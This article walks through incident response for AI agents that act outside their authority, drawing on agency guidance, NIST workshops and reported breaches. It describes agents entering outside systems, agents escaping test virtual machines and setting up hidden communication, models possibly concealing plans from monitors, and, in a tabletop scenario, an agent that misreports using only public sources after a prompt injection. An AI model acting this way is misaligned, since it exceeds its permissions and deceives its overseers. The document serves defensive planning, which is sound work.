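The second practice concerns people. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists severity scores, drills, a way for outsiders to report problems, independent auditors, and a risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment. Senior leaders must find the risk acceptable before work starts. One assessment can cover several runs, which saves time but could let an old approval carry over to a more capable model.

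The channel for reports from outside the company is easy to neglect and may be the most important. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI did, so a developer may first learn of an incident from an outsider.

Mitiga's co-founder adds that a company should list every agent it runs, with its owner, its access and the model behind it. Without such a list, an engineer responding to a misbehaving agent may spend an hour finding out who owns it. The agencies also want a written policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios and is enforced automatically where possible. For a small company, the most valuable rule in that policy might be that the engineer on call can stop any agent without asking permission and won't be blamed for a false alarm.

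### Detect

The third practice starts with defining each agent's intended boundary, because operators can't recognise unexpected activity until they know what to expect. The agencies then recommend monitoring the model, the scaffolding, the computer it runs on and the network. They also suggest canaries, such as a fake login that no legitimate task would use, so any attempt to use it sets off an alarm.

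Monitors also need protection. Agents should not be able to access the monitoring software or its logs. If the monitor is an AI model, the text it reads could manipulate it, so the agencies advise treating an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor.

Participants at a NIST workshop in May were concerned that conventional monitoring may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The workshop had more than 400 participants, and NIST published its findings on 2 November as Internal Report 8621, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Participants were discussing the state of the field, not the ten practices, which came five months later. They also wanted records of the agent's reasoning, which help only if the reasoning is informative. OpenAI tests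 for this during training and before deployment, because a monitor can more easily catch a model that writes down its intention to cheat than one that leaves it out.

Mitiga's co-founder complains that the four layers omit identity records, which show the accounts, permissions and access tokens an agent used. When an agent opens a file in an online accounting service, the service writes its own log entry, which the agent normally can't alter. BeyondTrust's expert views the advice more favourably and considers identity its strongest part, although the agencies rarely use the word. Both firms have an interest in the subject, but the ROGUE-AI tests also support keeping these records. They showed that agents don't reliably report the harm they do, so an operator needs a record that the agent didn't write.

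The volume of activity is another reason. BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million commands that coding agents requested over four weeks, in response to about 132,000 user requests. A log of only the user requests would have about one entry for every ten commands the agents requested.

Several companies have been slow to discover or disclose what their agents did. The Mitiga article gives three examples from the companies' disclosures.

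| Event | Reported delay | What the delay measures |
|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | 72 days | From the event to its discovery |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian government system | 84 days | From the event to the notification |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | About four months | From the event to Google's confirmation |

These figures come second-hand from one critic, and they shouldn't be averaged because they measure different things. The 84 days could be 80 days in which nobody knew and four days of paperwork, or the other way round. Better monitoring would help in the first case and faster decisions in the second.

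Victims also lose evidence during these delays. According to the same article, organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. A victim told after 84 days has six days left to save the earliest entries, and one told after four months lost them about a month earlier. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories locked their systems down quickly after the summer's breakouts, but that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't improved as fast. The three delays are consistent with that view, though they don't show whether detection has improved since.

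### Respond

Responders have to preserve evidence and stop the agent, and doing one can interfere with the other. Switching off a machine may erase part of the record, while leaving it on gives the agent more time to act. The agencies want operators to save the model's weights, its environment, its logs and the actions that controls rejected, as far as an investigation needs them. The rejected actions show what else the agent tried. Saving all this automatically during normal operation removes most of the conflict.

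An investigator can't rely on rerunning the incident. Participants in NIST's workshop pointed out that an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions, so the saved record may be the only good evidence. The agencies advise having people verify the important facts and using models from a different family to cross-check them. A model related to the one under investigation might make the same mistakes.

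Stopping the activity means automatically ending the affected runs and pausing similar agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that shutdown policies should also cover cases where a monitor fails or is tampered with. An operator that can no longer see what its agent is doing would therefore stop it without waiting for signs of misconduct.

Unplugging one computer may not stop an agent that has access to many connected services. The workshop's participants wanted more attention to containment by authorisation, which means withdrawing the agent's permissions wherever it can act. But a company can cancel only the credentials it controls. In October, OpenCode, which hosts a service for coding agents, told some users that their access keys for other companies' models had been exposed. Users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in a night.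 Only the company that issued a key could cancel it, and the account holder, who might not know about the leak, had to ask for this.

Responders can also shut down more than they need to. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns in its framework for incident response that an organisation may suspend its entire system if it can't tell how far an incident has spread. If a hospital stops all its scheduling agents because one of them misused a login, patients suffer the consequences. Good records can help an organisation see how far the incident has spread and shut down less of the system.

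Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill. The organisation orders its agents to stop, including those that work as a team, then checks that they are doing nothing and can no longer reach any system. The check matters because an agent may report that it has stopped while it can still use its tools.

### Recover

The seventh practice is to set conditions for restarting. The operator rebuilds from copies it has verified, fixes or reports the weaknesses the agent used, and tests the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls. The operator should also show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Someone then records the decision and the remaining risk.

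A single successful replay is weak evidence if the agent behaves differently each time. Even 20 successes in 20 replays are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate as high as 14%.

An incident during training poses an extra problem because the model may learn from the developer's response. If a developer penalises a model each time its written reasoning mentions a plan to get around a limit, the model might give up such plans, or it might stop writing them down. The agencies therefore ask for "training-safe" recovery, which neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect next time.

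OpenAI's pause in September ended with a restart of this kind. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training resumed on 1 October, using a stored collection of web pages instead of the live internet. OpenAI then had its own agents attack the new setup. They found ways out of the virtual machines meant to isolate them, and a hidden way to communicate. OpenAI says it fixed flaws in the virtual machines and added checks for agents that try to collaborate. Testing containment with capable agents was useful here because it exposed flaws in the first version. OpenAI hasn't said which improvements would justify giving its models internet access again, so its condition for relaxing the new limits is much less clear than its condition for restarting.

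### Report

The agencies say an operator should first notify anyone whose system its agent compromised or used, even if the agent only used that system to reach another target. The operator should also share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' incident responders. After meeting its legal duties, it can voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to centres at NIST and the NSA. These reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as the damage to computers. Where appropriate, the operator should also disclose the incident publicly as early as feasible.

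The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates formal reports to a government body from the ongoing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. Near-misses probably belong in the exchange, since a company is more likely to describe an embarrassing one if doing so doesn't open a formal case.

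Apart from the state laws on large developers, US law requires little of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* explains that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. A pending rule would require operators of critical infrastructure to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. A company that took months to notice an incident could still meet that deadline, so such rules do more to improve reporting than detection.

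Lawyers may slow notification down too. The National Law Review article advises companies to put investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, which can keep the findings confidential in court. This ordinary legal advice conflicts with giving transcripts to a victim who may sue. Before an incident, a company should decide what it will share and write that into its contracts. Participants in NIST's workshop also wanted contracts to specify who must notify whom.

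Mitiga's co-founder is right that the victims get little help. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. In about half of them, the actions reached an outside party. Under the ten practices, laboratories should inform these outsiders, but there is no guidance for the outsiders themselves. He advises them to publish a contact that a laboratory can find, keep logs for longer, and report the event as an ordinary intrusion, most of which is cheap to do.

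### A tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident without touching live systems. Many of these exercises begin with an attacker, but one for AI agents can begin with an accident. An analysis in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) found that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional. Those incidents predate today's agents, so the figure may not hold for them, but it is a reason to include accidents in the exercise.

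Suppose a furniture company uses a research agent to compare fabrics. At 10:00 on Monday a fabric supplier calls the company's switchboard. Over the weekend somebody used the login of a buyer who left the company last year to enter the supplier's ordering system and download other customers' prices. The person running the exercise knows that the agent found the login in an old shared document, but the players don't.

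| Stage | Decision | Who takes it | How a failed plan shows itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Which agents could have done this, and what can each one reach? | The agent's owner, the head of research | Nobody has a list, or two people each think the other owns the agent |
| Detect | Is this an incident, and how severe? | The head of security | The switchboard takes a message and nobody calls back |
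| Respond | Stop one agent or all the research agents, and what to save first? | The engineer on call | The engineer needs approval from a manager who is on a plane |
| Recover | Restart, and with what access? | The chief operating officer | The only argument for restarting is that the work is late |
| Report | What to tell the supplier, its customers and the authorities, and when? | The chief operating officer, with a lawyer | The supplier learns more from its own logs than from the company |

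The organiser should make the players demonstrate their answers. If the engineer says the agent can be stopped, the engineer should stop a test copy, and a colleague should check that its old credentials no longer work. The agents that probed Epoch AI's website sent about three requests a second. If staff took 45 minutes to find someone with the authority to stop agents working at that rate, the agents would send about 8,100 more requests in the meantime.

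The players then receive the agent's final message, in which it says it used only public sources. A team that accepts this has failed the detection stage, because the supplier's log shows otherwise. Next, the players learn that the agent left the login in a note that a second research agent has read. Stopping the first agent is no longer enough. The supplier has to cancel the login, because the furniture company can't. If the company waited to finish its investigation before calling the supplier, the login still works and the second agent can use it.

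The organiser then reveals that a web page the agent visited contained hidden text telling it to sign in. By the agencies' definition, this may no longer be a control incident. The repair is different because the company now has to look at what its agent reads, but it still has to call the supplier. If the players spend twenty minutes arguing over the label before making that call, the procedure depends too much on the label.

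Finally, the supplier finds that the agent first entered its systems 40 days ago. The furniture company keeps its logs for only 30 days, so it can't say what the agent did in the first ten days. It has to tell the supplier this, and its chief operating officer has to decide whether to restart the agent without knowing what it did then. Restarting it without access to suppliers' systems might be acceptable, but restoring its old permissions would be hard to defend.

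The company should record how long it took to reach the head of security, stop the agent and call the supplier, then repeat the exercise with a different scenario a few months later. Shorter times would show that staff had become better at the exercise, but the company would need a technical test to find out whether its monitors would catch a real agent.

### When one organisation can't contain it

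An engineer at one company can't stop agents running on other people's computers in several countries. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) discuss emergencies in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They worry about failures that spread through essential services, and argue that comprehensive emergency protocols could reduce the danger.

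The first signs would probably appear in the logs of a developer, a cloud company or a victim. A government would learn of them only if somebody reported them, and in the United States most such reporting is voluntary. As the UN panel warned, no single organisation sees the whole pattern, so near-misses are worth reporting even though most will prove unimportant.

It is less clear who could act, because the ten practices are voluntary and give no official the power to order a shutdown. Acting across borders is harder still. Australia could secure its own health portals, but stopping the agent at its source depended on a company in the United States, which reportedly took 84 days to notify Australia. Singapore and others want UN members to explore creating an international institution, which might help in such a case.

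AppSec Adventures' *CISA and JCDC Host AI Cybersecurity Tabletop Exercise* (2025) describes a four-hour simulation of a related problem, in which more than 50 experts from government and industry practised responding together to attacks on AI-enabled systems. Such exercises are useful practice in finding the right people and sharing information. But the owner of a system under attack wants the intruder out, whereas the owner of a misbehaving agent may doubt that anything is wrong, or may not want to switch off a product that customers rely on.

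NIST plans more workshops and tabletop exercises. At its May workshop, NIST proposed separating work on attacks against AI from work on misuse and malfunction, which would focus on harm to national security and public safety. Participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. If so, a plan that starts with a meeting will be too slow, and governments would have to agree in advance on what a duty officer or an automatic control may do alone. Two countries could start small by testing whether an official in one can reach a developer in the other at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and get a harmless test agent stopped within an hour.
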